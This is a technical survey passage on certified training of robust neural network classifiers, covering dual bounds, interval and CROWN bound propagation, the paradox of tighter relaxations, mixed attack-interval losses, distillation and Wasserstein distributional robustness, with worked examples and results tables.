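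The dual network also computes the best multipliers when the first unit's free slope is 0.7. Changing the multiplier −0.7 to −0.9 gives −0.03, the bound from Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) generalises this by showing that each of the popular fast bounds evaluates the Lagrangian relaxation at one choice of multipliers, computed in a single backward pass.

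The rough guess is off by 0.1 in four of the multipliers, which lowers the bound by 0.28, but the result is still better than the interval bound. A worse guess can give a lower bound than the interval method does. For example, setting the margin's multiplier to 1 and the rest to zero gives −3.75, which is valid but useless. A network that predicts multipliers therefore cannot produce a false certificate, but its predictions must be fairly accurate for the certificate to be helpful.

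### Training the classifier and the verifier together

The best multipliers differ from image to image and change whenever the classifier's weights do. Finding them by subgradient steps for every image in every batch would make training very slow. Raghunathan and colleagues avoided this problem in their semidefinite method by using one set of dual variables for all images. Dvijotham and colleagues kept separate multipliers for each image but trained a second network to predict them. Images resemble one another, so what this network learns from some of them should carry over to the rest.

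They call the classifier the predictor and the second network the verifier. The verifier receives the predictor's activations and a label, and outputs λ. For one rival class, the training loss is

(1 − κ)·L(z_N, y) + κ·log(1 + exp(−g(λ))),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the dual bound. (The paper prints the second term as log(1 − g(λ)), in this notation. That is undefined once the guaranteed margin reaches 1, so the missing exponential is probably a misprint.) One step of training runs as follows.

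1. Draw a batch, run the predictor on it, and compute the limits in the same pass.
2. Run the verifier on the activations to get λ.
3. Evaluate g(λ) by solving the small problems in closed form, and compute the loss.
4. Take a descent step on the verifier's weights, which tightens the bound.
5. Take a descent step on the predictor's weights, which improves its classifications and makes them easier to certify.

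Both networks minimize the same loss, so the weights can be updated without first solving an inner problem to optimality. The radius starts small, as in Wong and Kolter's training, and increases linearly from zero to its full value over the first half of training. A very weak ℓ1 penalty on λ encourages the verifier to keep all but a few multipliers near zero.

Any λ is valid, so a certificate depends only on evaluating g(λ) correctly, and nobody has to trust the verifier network. A network could also predict the free slopes in Wong and Kolter's dual, which must lie between 0 and 1, because a sigmoid on its outputs would keep them in that range. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that this approach would not work with constrained dual variables because a neural network's outputs are only approximate. Still, the unconstrained dual applies more widely, since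 it covers many operations besides ReLUs, the only ones for which those slopes exist.

### Three designs for the verifier

The simplest verifier always outputs zero. It has no weights to train, and training with this constant verifier amounts to training on interval bounds.

The direct verifier has a separate small network, with 200 hidden units, for each layer. Each network predicts its layer's multipliers from only that layer's activations and the label. This is a limitation because the best multiplier for one unit can depend on units in distant layers. In the two-unit example, −0.7 is the best multiplier for the first unit only because the second unit's limits give that second unit a slope of 0.7.

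The backward-forward verifier passes information between layers in a pattern borrowed from dynamic programming. Each term of g(λ) involves the multipliers of at most two neighbouring operations, so in principle one could start at the last layer and work down, recording for every possible value of λₖ the best bound obtainable from the layers above. A second sweep, from the input upwards, would then read off the best multipliers one layer at a time. But a table covering every possible value of a long vector has no compact form, so Dvijotham and colleagues replace it with a short summary vector. Small networks compute the summaries from the top layer down, and others then work back up, computing λₖ from each summary and the previous layer's multipliers. They train all of these networks jointly, like the rest of the verifier.

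### Results in 2018

For a fair comparison, Dvijotham and colleagues used an architecture similar to Wong and Kolter's, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units.

| Data set | ε | Training | Clean error | Attack error (PGD) | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | PGD | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
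| MNIST | 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | PGD | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | PGD | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

Predictor-verifier training beat Wong and Kolter's first method on every measure and trained much faster. Its lead over the improved version that Wong and colleagues published in the same year is less clear. On MNIST, the improved method reached a certified error of 4.48% with a small network and the exact bound, and 3.67% with a large network. Its best certified error on CIFAR-10 was 78.2%, at a radius of 8/255. Dvijotham and colleagues used a slightly smaller radius of 0.03, or 7.65/255, and cropped the images to 28 × 28 pixels, so part of predictor-verifier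 training's five-point lead may come from the easier task.

The predictor-verifier networks had lower attack errors than the PGD-trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the PGD-trained networks in this comparison were small. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' much larger network had an attack error of 54.2%. On MNIST, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues later got an attack error of 1.34% by training with PGD at twice the test radius and choosing the best of several network sizes (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2018).

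Certified networks were also quick to verify. With 15 milliseconds of computation per MNIST image, the bounds on their error were already close to the error an attack caused. Dvijotham and colleagues could not verify any convolutional network trained with PGD, so they switched to smaller, fully connected ones with an extra ℓ1 penalty. Even those had weaker bounds than the certified networks at every time limit.

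The weight κ controls the trade-off between clean error and certified error. On MNIST and SVHN the best setting was κ = 1, which drops the ordinary classification loss. On CIFAR-10 the chosen setting was κ = 0.5. Raising it to 1 with the direct verifier lowered the certified error to 70.79% but raised the clean error by eight points, to 59.38%.

### How much the learned multipliers added

To compare the three verifiers, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a network with each at κ = 1. They took the certified errors below directly from the verifiers' outputs, without optimising λ further.

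| Data set | Verifier | Clean error | Attack error (PGD) | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Constant | 1.29% | 3.08% | 5.00% |
| MNIST | Direct | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| MNIST | Backward-forward | 1.28% | 3.07% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | Constant | 24.80% | 38.03% | 45.92% |
| SVHN | Direct | 22.50% | 35.98% | 42.93% |
| SVHN | Backward-forward | 16.59% | 33.14% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 60.12% | 69.32% | 72.21% |
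| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backward-forward | 58.89% | 68.05% | 71.36% |

The constant verifier does worst on all three data sets, but only narrowly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The direct verifier certifies 56 more images out of 10,000 on MNIST, and its advantage on CIFAR-10 is 1.4 percentage points. The gap is larger on SVHN, where the backward-forward verifier has a certified error 4.4 points lower than the constant verifier's and a clean error 8.2 points lower. These are single figures for each design, with no indication of how much they would vary between runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

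The constant verifier's networks don't show an unusually wide gap between attack error and certified error, as they should if the interval bound were much looser than the others during training. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 2.9 points with the constant verifier and 3.1 and 3.3 with the learned ones. On SVHN, the constant verifier's gap lies between the other two, and it is the widest only on MNIST, by about a third of a point. Training had evidently adapted the classifiers' weights until even the interval bounds were fairly tight. The learned multipliers allowed some freedom in choosing those weights, which shows up as lower clean error, though the difference is substantial only on SVHN.

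Some of the remaining advantage may not require learning. The constant verifier bounds each class score separately, even though the scores share hidden units. Suppose a unit's output h lies between 1 and 2, the true class's score is 3h and the rival's is 2h. The margin is h, which is at least 1, but subtracting the rival's upper bound from the true class's lower bound gives 3 − 4 = −1. Setting the last layer's multipliers to −c and the others to zero removes this error without a verifier network. Gowal and colleagues tested the equivalent change in interval training, and it cut the certified error of a small MNIST network by about 13% in relative terms, though at the much larger radius of 0.4. The direct verifier's improvement on MNIST, from 5.00% to 4.44%, is a relative reduction of 11%.

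The ablation also bears on whether tight relaxations are useful in general. On MNIST, the constant verifier's 5.00% is below the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter obtained with their tighter relaxation, but their method was clearly better on SVHN. This evidence is only suggestive, because differences in the training schedules could explain either result. Within months, Gowal and colleagues, including six of the seven people behind predictor-verifier training, acted on it by dropping the second network and training on intervals alone. Their results were better on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost identical on SVHN.

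### Later uses in verification

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, restated the layerwise dual as a tool for both verification and training, but later work has used it mostly to verify trained networks. Branch-and-bound verifiers use it when they split a hard problem into cases (an unstable ReLU is either on or off) and bound each case. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives its bounds from a Lagrangian dual with extra multipliers for constraints inferred during the search. According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), mainstream branch-and-bound verifiers also use the dual to choose which unit to split next.

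*Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (2021) also uses learned multipliers. It trains two graph neural networks that take the network being verified as input. One chooses which units to split, and the other computes a feasible dual solution of the convex relaxation. This solution gives a valid bound, as the verifier's output does in predictor-verifier training.

Predicting multipliers should help more when verifying a trained network than during training. The trained network's weights are fixed and cannot adapt to make a loose bound tight, so the tightness depends entirely on the multipliers. Branch and bound also solves thousands of closely related problems on the same network, which is when a learned predictor is most likely to save more computation than its training requires.

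## Bound propagation and why tighter bounds can train worse

Most current verifiers bound the margin by passing linear inequalities through the network layer by layer, a technique called bound propagation. They don't write down a dual problem, but the coefficients they compute are dual variables, so their bounds are valid for the same reason as the dual network's. In most experiments, training with these bounds produced worse networks than training with interval arithmetic, whose bounds are usually far looser. Researchers had expected the tighter bounds to train better networks.

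### Linear bounds are dual solutions

Fast-Lin and CROWN, two methods from 2018, start from the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs and work backward.

1. Replace each ReLU output with a straight line in the unit's input. The line lies below the ReLU if the output has a positive coefficient and above it if the coefficient is negative, so the replacement can only lower the margin.
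2. Substitute the equation of the linear layer, which leaves a linear function of the outputs one layer down.
3. Repeat until only the network's input remains, then use the dual norm to minimise over the ball.

Take the earlier network with two hidden units, where x = (0.6, 0.2), ε = 0.5 and the margin is the first output minus the second, plus 0.85. The first output has a positive coefficient, so a line of slope α through the origin replaces it. The second has a negative coefficient, so the upper edge of its triangle, 0.7a₂ + 0.42, replaces it. This gives

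margin ≥ αa₁ − 0.7a₂ + 0.43 = (α − 0.7)x₁ + (α + 0.7)x₂ + 0.43.

For the same example, the dual network had ν = (−α, 0.7) and ν̂₀ = (0.7 − α, −0.7 − α), which are the coefficients above with their signs reversed. The 0.42 is the relaxation charge. More generally, Salman and colleagues show that for any valid choice of lines, the backward pass sets the multipliers of the relaxed problem to feasible values, and the bound is the dual objective at those values.

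The methods differ only in the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin makes it parallel to the upper edge, as Wong and Kolter do, and gets −0.03 here. CROWN uses slope 1 if u is greater than −ℓ and slope 0 otherwise, and gets −0.05.

α-CROWN, a later version, starts from CROWN's slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, clipping each one to the range from 0 to 1. Every setting of the slopes is a feasible dual solution, so this is ascent on the dual objective. In the example, the gradient with respect to α is −0.2 whenever α is above 0.7. With a step size of 0.5, three steps take α from 1 to 0.7 and the bound from −0.05 to 0.01, the exact minimum of the linear programme.

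In deeper networks, the slopes also affect the limits of later layers. Optimising the slopes to tighten those limits makes the triangles smaller, so the bound can exceed the minimum of a linear programme built with the original limits, but not the bound obtained by solving a linear programme for every limit and every margin.

### The gap that remains

Salman and colleagues computed that best possible bound on a cluster of 1,000 machines. In their MNIST error rates, given earlier, the bound still left a large gap for networks not trained on a dual bound. For ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also compared the largest radius they could certify with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example.

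On MNIST, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the dual bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2 for every network. Solving the programmes exactly improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes. Some of the gap may be due to PGD, since a better attack might succeed at a smaller radius.

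The barrier applies to relaxations that tie a unit's output only to its summed input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by tying the output to each value in the sum. The two-unit network shows why this helps. Its linear programme reached its minimum at (0.3, −0.3), where the second unit's triangle allowed an output of 0.84. That value is a weighted average of the unit's outputs at two corners of the ball, but the same weights average the corners themselves to (0.7, 0.1). The triangle also allowed 0.84 at (0.3, −0.3) because it depends only on x₁ − x₂, which is 0.6 at both points.

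Under the tighter relaxation, the points must average to (0.3, −0.3) itself. Since −0.3 is the lowest value of x₂ in the ball, they must all have x₂ = −0.3. The unit is active at all such points, so its output is exactly 0.6. This raises the lower bound on the margin from 0.01 to 0.25, the true minimum.

Salman and colleagues knew that interval training could produce good certified networks despite its loose bounds, but they still expected that "in all cases, tighter estimates should lead to better results".

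### Training on intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs about as much computation as two forward passes. A linear layer maps the centres of the intervals as usual and multiplies their half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU clips both limits at zero. IBP is equivalent to setting every hidden multiplier to zero in the layerwise dual. Training puts the resulting margins into the cross-entropy, which still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

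Training is difficult at the start, when each layer greatly widens the intervals. With 1,000 inputs per unit and standard random weights, whose average absolute value is about 0.036, one linear layer makes the intervals about 36 times wider, and the ReLU removes only about half of that width. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε from zero over hundreds of epochs while shifting the objective's emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound.

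*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the main methods in one code base, describes later remedies. Rescaling the initial weights keeps interval growth constant from layer to layer, and an extra penalty controls how many units are active, inactive or unstable. Batch normalisation also helps, although it had loosened the bound of Wong and colleagues.

CROWN-IBP computes the hidden units' limits with intervals and then makes one backward pass of CROWN from the margins. This avoids a separate backward pass for every hidden unit, the step that takes the most computation in Wong and Kolter's method. The usual version trains on a weighted average of the two bounds, gradually shifting the weight from the CROWN-IBP bound to the interval bound as ε grows. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound.

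### The paradox

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted certified images against radius for each relaxation, and computed the area under the curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

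| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity | Certified error, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified error, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 13.2% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 16.3% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, no shift to IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 24.6% | 75.7% |
| Fixed slopes | 3.00 | Yes | No | 30.2% | 77.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 29.8% | Out of memory |

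The loosest relaxation did best on both data sets. Across six combinations of data set and architecture, CROWN-IBP was the only tighter relaxation to beat it, by 0.7 points on a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST.

The result for hBox is the most puzzling. Like IBP, hBox uses flat limits for unstable units, but it keeps the exact equations for stable ones. For any fixed weights, it certifies every input that IBP certifies, so the weights found by IBP training would do at least as well under hBox. Yet training a fully connected MNIST network with hBox gave a certified error of 43.0%, compared with 26.0% for IBP, so gradient descent failed to find the better weights. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier conjecture that tighter relaxations regularise the network too strongly, because the hBox loss is never higher than the IBP loss at the same weights.

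### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the worse training to two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights, one of which is discontinuity. Their example is a unit that computes max(0, x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and training can change the weight w. If the margin is this output plus 1, its true minimum over x is 1 for every w from −1 to 1.

| w | IBP | CROWN | Fixed slopes |
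|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CROWN's bound falls from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, because its lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1, but the network is as safe as before. The table also shows that CROWN can be looser than IBP, although it is much tighter on typical networks.

hBox has jumps of its own, and the gradient can point away from them. Suppose two such units are identical and the margin is one minus the other, so it is always 0. While the units are unstable, the hBox bound is −(1 + w), which is −1.9 at w = 0.9. Raising w to 1 would make the units stable and the bound exact. But just below 1 the bound improves as w falls, so gradient ascent moves w the other way.

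The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of a small step in the first layer's weights. With IBP, the bound is piecewise linear. With fixed slopes or CROWN, the slope u/(u − ℓ) is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and each layer multiplies such ratios together. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. CROWN-IBP, whose hidden limits come from intervals, reduces this to 20,100. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But these degrees are worst cases, and a high degree with tiny coefficients would not hurt training.

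The experiments support the explanation but don't isolate each cause. Jovanović and colleagues observed both jumps and high sensitivity during real training runs, and the ranking of the relaxations stayed the same under different initialisations, optimisers, learning rates and regularisation. But the five relaxations differ in many ways at once, and repairing one property usually made another worse. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, removes the switch at w = 0 but creates a jump where a unit becomes inactive. None of the repaired relaxations beat IBP.

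They came closest to a controlled test of IBP by deliberately loosening its bounds. Widening the bounds by 1 on each side before each ReLU raised the certified error on MNIST to 20.0%. They then widened the bounds by amounts that varied between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern, which made them tighter on average but discontinuous. With one jump per unit of input, the certified error was 18.2%, so a few jumps did less harm than the extra looseness. With 1,000 jumps, it was 43.0%, and results varied widely between runs. Some of that harm may come from distorted gradients rather than the jumps themselves, because the sawtooth also makes the bounds change about 1,000 times faster between jumps.

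### Later evidence

If tighter bounds train worse because they are harder to optimise, a better optimiser should remove the disadvantage. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random perturbations of those weights, which turns abrupt jumps in the loss into gradual changes. One version estimates the gradient from loss values alone, so it works even for bounds without a usable derivative. The other uses gradients and needs much less computation. With tight relaxations, both versions beat the best existing methods on the same architecture in many settings. This is good evidence for Jovanović and colleagues' explanation, although Mao and colleagues still judge intervals the most effective bound for training.

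Whether tighter bounds train worse also depends on the radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used an automatic search to set how far CROWN-IBP shifts to the interval bound. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an almost complete shift was essential for a low certified error. At 2/255, keeping more of the CROWN bound worked better, and the tuned method reached 39.1% certified error, against 44.0% for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large radii. A smaller radius leaves fewer units unstable, which may mean fewer jumps for the optimiser to cross.

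IBP training also brings a network's interval bounds closer to its true range of outputs, while training without IBP does not, according to findings cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The constant-verifier experiments of Dvijotham and colleagues suggested the same. A bound's tightness on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave once the weights have been trained with it.

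Tight relaxations can still be useful as a penalty. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalises the gap between a network's output and the minimum of its linear programme, and computes the gradient from the programme's dual variables. The aim is to speed up optimisation over a trained network, and some solving times fell by up to four orders of magnitude. Tsay did not test robust classifiers.

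### Mixing attacks with intervals

Since about 2020, most progress has come from making the interval loss less demanding. SABR does this by shrinking the region it bounds.

1. Run PGD inside the ball to find a damaging input.
2. Place a box of radius τε around that input, where τ is between 0 and 1, and shift the box if necessary so that it fits inside the ball.
3. Propagate intervals from this small box and put the resulting margins into the cross-entropy loss.

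The result is an upper bound on the loss only inside the small box. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR weakens the bound further by shrinking the intervals towards zero at every ReLU.

TAPS propagates intervals from the whole ball through the network's first layers, then runs PGD through the remaining layers, searching within the resulting box of hidden values. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each incorrect class because certification must rule out all of them. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

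MTL-IBP, the simplest of the three approaches, averages the two losses:

(1 − κ)·(loss at the PGD input) + κ·(loss from the interval bound),

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the bound. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its attack searches a ball larger than ε, so even the first term may exceed the worst case inside the ball.

None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table compares two of them on the two-unit network and on the earlier one-dimensional margin, 1 − 30·max(0, x − 0.15) with ε = 0.2. The gradient of that margin is zero at the input, so PGD started there does not move.

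| Loss | Two-unit network | One-dimensional margin |
|---|---|---|
| At the PGD input | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| MTL-IBP, κ = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| SABR, τ = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| True worst case | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Full interval bound | 1.01 | 0.97 |

On the two-unit network, PGD finds the worst input, and both mixed losses lie between the true value and the much higher interval bound. On the other network, PGD doesn't find the worst input, SABR's small box misses the dangerous region, and the region raises the MTL-IBP loss only slightly.

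As with random projections, the training loss does not have to be a true bound, because a verifier computes the certificate after training. Training uses only the crudest version of the dual bound, with hidden multipliers set to zero, and applies it to part of the ball, part of the network or a fraction of the loss. De Palma calls such a loss expressive if one parameter moves it continuously and monotonically from the attack loss to the full bound. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, which averages the margins before computing the loss, are all expressive.

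### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, which is a network with the same architecture already trained with PGD. Such teachers are more accurate than certified networks but almost impossible to certify. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a clean error of 11.8%, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student trained with this teacher had a certified error of 35.6% on the same images.

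De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for how far perturbations can move the student's last hidden layer from the teacher's values for the unperturbed image. Like the loss, the penalty mixes values at a PGD input with interval bounds. Over six runs at 2/255, CC-Dist lowered the average clean error from 20.2% to 18.4% and the certified error from 36.5% to 35.6%. At 8/255, only the clean error improved clearly, by about one percentage point.

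*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which changes the attack term of MTL-IBP and keeps the interval term. The student is trained to match, at the PGD input, the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unperturbed image. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the new term is smallest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and a rival 0.05, the ideal margin is log 18 ≈ 2.9. The paper suggests that this makes the objective smoother. Unlike the attack loss it replaces, the new term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

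When both methods used AD-CERT's settings, AD-CERT's certified error at 2/255 was 5.4 points lower than CC-Dist's. Most of that difference probably reflects tuning, because CC-Dist's certified error was 40.2% with those settings but 35.6% in De Palma's own experiments.

### Certified error in 2025 and 2026

The table gives results for CIFAR-10. All the networks use the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, and all the certificates come from branch and bound.

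| Method | Results from | Clean error, 2/255 | Certified error, 2/255 | Clean error, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 32.51% | 44.01% | 51.49% | 64.72% |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 32.40% | 42.89% | 51.75% | 67.41% |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 22.14% | 36.39% | 47.29% | 64.66% |
| TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 25.56% | 38.73% | 50.04% | 64.75% |
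| STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 22.95% | 35.79% | 48.51% | 64.89% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 21.18% | 35.59% | 45.72% | 64.59% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 30.82% | 44.01% | 49.02% | 64.65% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 23.67% | 39.06% | 47.53% | 65.59% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 19.85% | 35.56% | 43.94% | 65.74% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 20.13% | 35.46% | 45.82% | 64.73% |
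| CC-Dist | De Palma | 18.41% | 35.57% | 44.82% | 64.95% |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 20.79% | 34.92% | 46.31% | 64.16% |

At 2/255, mixing attacks with intervals lowers both errors by around ten points compared with IBP. At 8/255, the certified errors of all methods except CROWN-IBP are within about two points of each other, and IBP is level with the newest methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

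SortNet, whose architecture prevents its outputs from changing faster than its input, does better at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists its certified error as 59.6%, with a competitive clean error of 45.2%. At 2/255, however, its certified error is 43.1%, well above what the mixed losses achieve.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Mao and colleagues found that earlier comparisons favoured new methods by comparing them with poorly tuned old ones. In the original publications, MTL-IBP's certified error at 2/255 was 10.4 points below that of IBP, but retraining both in one code base reduced the gap to 8.4 points. They also found faults in how earlier code updated the batch normalisation statistics.

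Kaulen and colleagues object to reporting only one configuration per method, because each method can trade clean error against certified error. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark and kept every configuration that no other beat on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR had the lowest clean errors and MTL-IBP the lowest certified errors. At 8/255, all four methods they tested had configurations in the best set.

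They also criticise the common practice of choosing hyperparameters on the test set, though they followed it in their main results to stay comparable with earlier work. When they chose hyperparameters on held-out training images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. The errors in the table are therefore probably somewhat lower than they would be on new images.

### Gains from the verifier

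Wong and colleagues' best certified errors in 2018 were 46.1% at 2/255 and 78.2% at 8/255. Part of the improvement since then comes from stronger verifiers. Wong's group certified their networks with the same relaxation they had trained on, whereas the recent results rely on branch and bound. A stronger verifier alone can lower the certified error by several points, as Salman and colleagues' exact solver did on MNIST.

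Mao and colleagues used one verifier for every method, so the differences between their results come from training. Moving from IBP to MTL-IBP lowered the certified error by 8.4 points at 2/255 and by 0.1 points at 8/255. But networks trained on mixed losses rely more on a strong verifier. De Palma found that, at 2/255, the share of images certified by CROWN or intervals peaked at a smaller distillation penalty than the share certified by branch and bound. The best training settings therefore depend on the verifier.

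A better verifier can lower certified error only as far as the attack error. In Mao and colleagues' results at 2/255, the gap between the two was 0.1 points for IBP, 2.0 for SABR and 3.3 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255 it was below one point for all three. A perfect verifier would therefore still leave MTL-IBP with a certified error of about 64% at 8/255, and any larger improvement would have to come from training or a different architecture.

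Longer verification times do not explain the recent rankings either. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the same configurations remained the best.

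## Replacing the fixed radius with a transport penalty

The methods described so far keep the fixed radius and simplify the network. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) instead keep the network and replace the radius with a penalty, weighted by γ, on how far the adversary moves each example. If γ is large enough, plain gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation, whereas PGD is not guaranteed to find it inside a fixed ball.

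### Moving the whole distribution

Let Q be a distribution of data, such as the training set with equal weight on every example. The adversary may replace it with another distribution P. Moving a unit of probability from x to z costs c(z, x), usually the squared distance or half of it. Changing a label has infinite cost, so only the inputs move. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the lowest average cost of any plan that turns Q into P. With a budget ρ, the adversary picks the P with the highest average loss among those with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

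Duality turns this search over distributions into a separate search for each example. Define the penalised loss

φ(x) = max over z of [ L(θ, z, y) − γ·c(z, x) ].

A theorem that Blanchet and Murthy proved in 2016 then gives

max over P with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of the average loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + the average of φ over Q ].

This equality holds even if the loss is not concave in the input. The average loss is linear in P and the transport cost is convex in P, so the adversary's problem is convex when it optimizes over distributions. Leaving the data unchanged has zero transport cost, so Slater's condition holds for any positive ρ. Replacing the shared transport budget with a penalty weighted by γ then lets the adversary perturb each example independently.

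The dual therefore doesn't have the gap that the layer-by-layer duals have. The difficulty is now in computing φ, which still requires maximising over z through the whole network. Any γ gives a valid bound, but only if φ is computed exactly or overestimated. Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of choosing ρ in advance, and train the weights to minimise the average of φ.

### A one-dimensional example

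Suppose there is one example, at 1, with loss z²/2 and transport cost (z − 1)²/2. If γ = 3, the adversary maximises z²/2 − 3(z − 1)²/2. The derivative, z − 3(z − 1), is zero at z = 1.5, so the adversary moves the example from 1 to 1.5. The loss there is 1.125, the cost is 0.125, and the penalised loss is 1.125 − 3 × 0.125 = 0.75.

For a budget of ρ = 0.125, the dual bound is 3 × 0.125 + 0.75 = 1.125. This equals the loss the adversary reached, so both the bound and the attack are optimal. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

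| γ | Moved input | Cost | Penalised loss | Loss reached | Dual bound for ρ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 1.925 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.69 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 50 | 5.5 | 60.5 | 5.64 |

As γ falls towards 1, the adversary moves further and further. At γ = 1 the penalty exactly cancels the curvature of the loss, which leaves the linear objective z − ½, and this has no maximum.

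### Why a large penalty makes the search easy

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most S per unit of distance. In the example, this smoothness constant is 1. If the transport cost is half the squared distance and γ is greater than S, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, as in Singla and Feizi's dual. The objective is then strongly concave and has a single maximum, and the error of gradient ascent shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the transport cost is the full squared distance, γ only needs to be greater than S/2.

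Each training step then has three parts.

1. Draw a training example x.
2. Starting from x, take gradient ascent steps in z on L(θ, z, y) − γ·c(z, x).
3. Hold z fixed and take an ordinary descent step on the weights, using the loss at z.

The loop is like PGD training with a penalty in place of the projection. But here the maximiser is unique and the loss is smooth, so Danskin's theorem does apply. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the training objective falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex problems. Stopping the inner search early adds an error that further training steps don't remove. This error is proportional to the search's shortfall divided by γ − S, so the guarantee weakens as γ approaches S.

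### The certificate

Training minimises φ on a sample, and the adversary may attack new data. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average loss under any distribution within ρ of the true data distribution is at most

γρ + the average of φ over the training set + an error term.

This bound holds for all weights, budgets and penalties at once, so it remains valid for the trained weights. The first two terms are tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the moves in training. Their sum then equals the average loss at the moved examples, as it did for γ = 3 above.

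The weak part of the bound is its error term, which grows roughly as √(d/n) for d weights and n training examples. For a million weights and 60,000 images, this is about 4 before multiplying by any constants, which is too large to be useful when the loss is normally below 1. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave the error term out of their plots.

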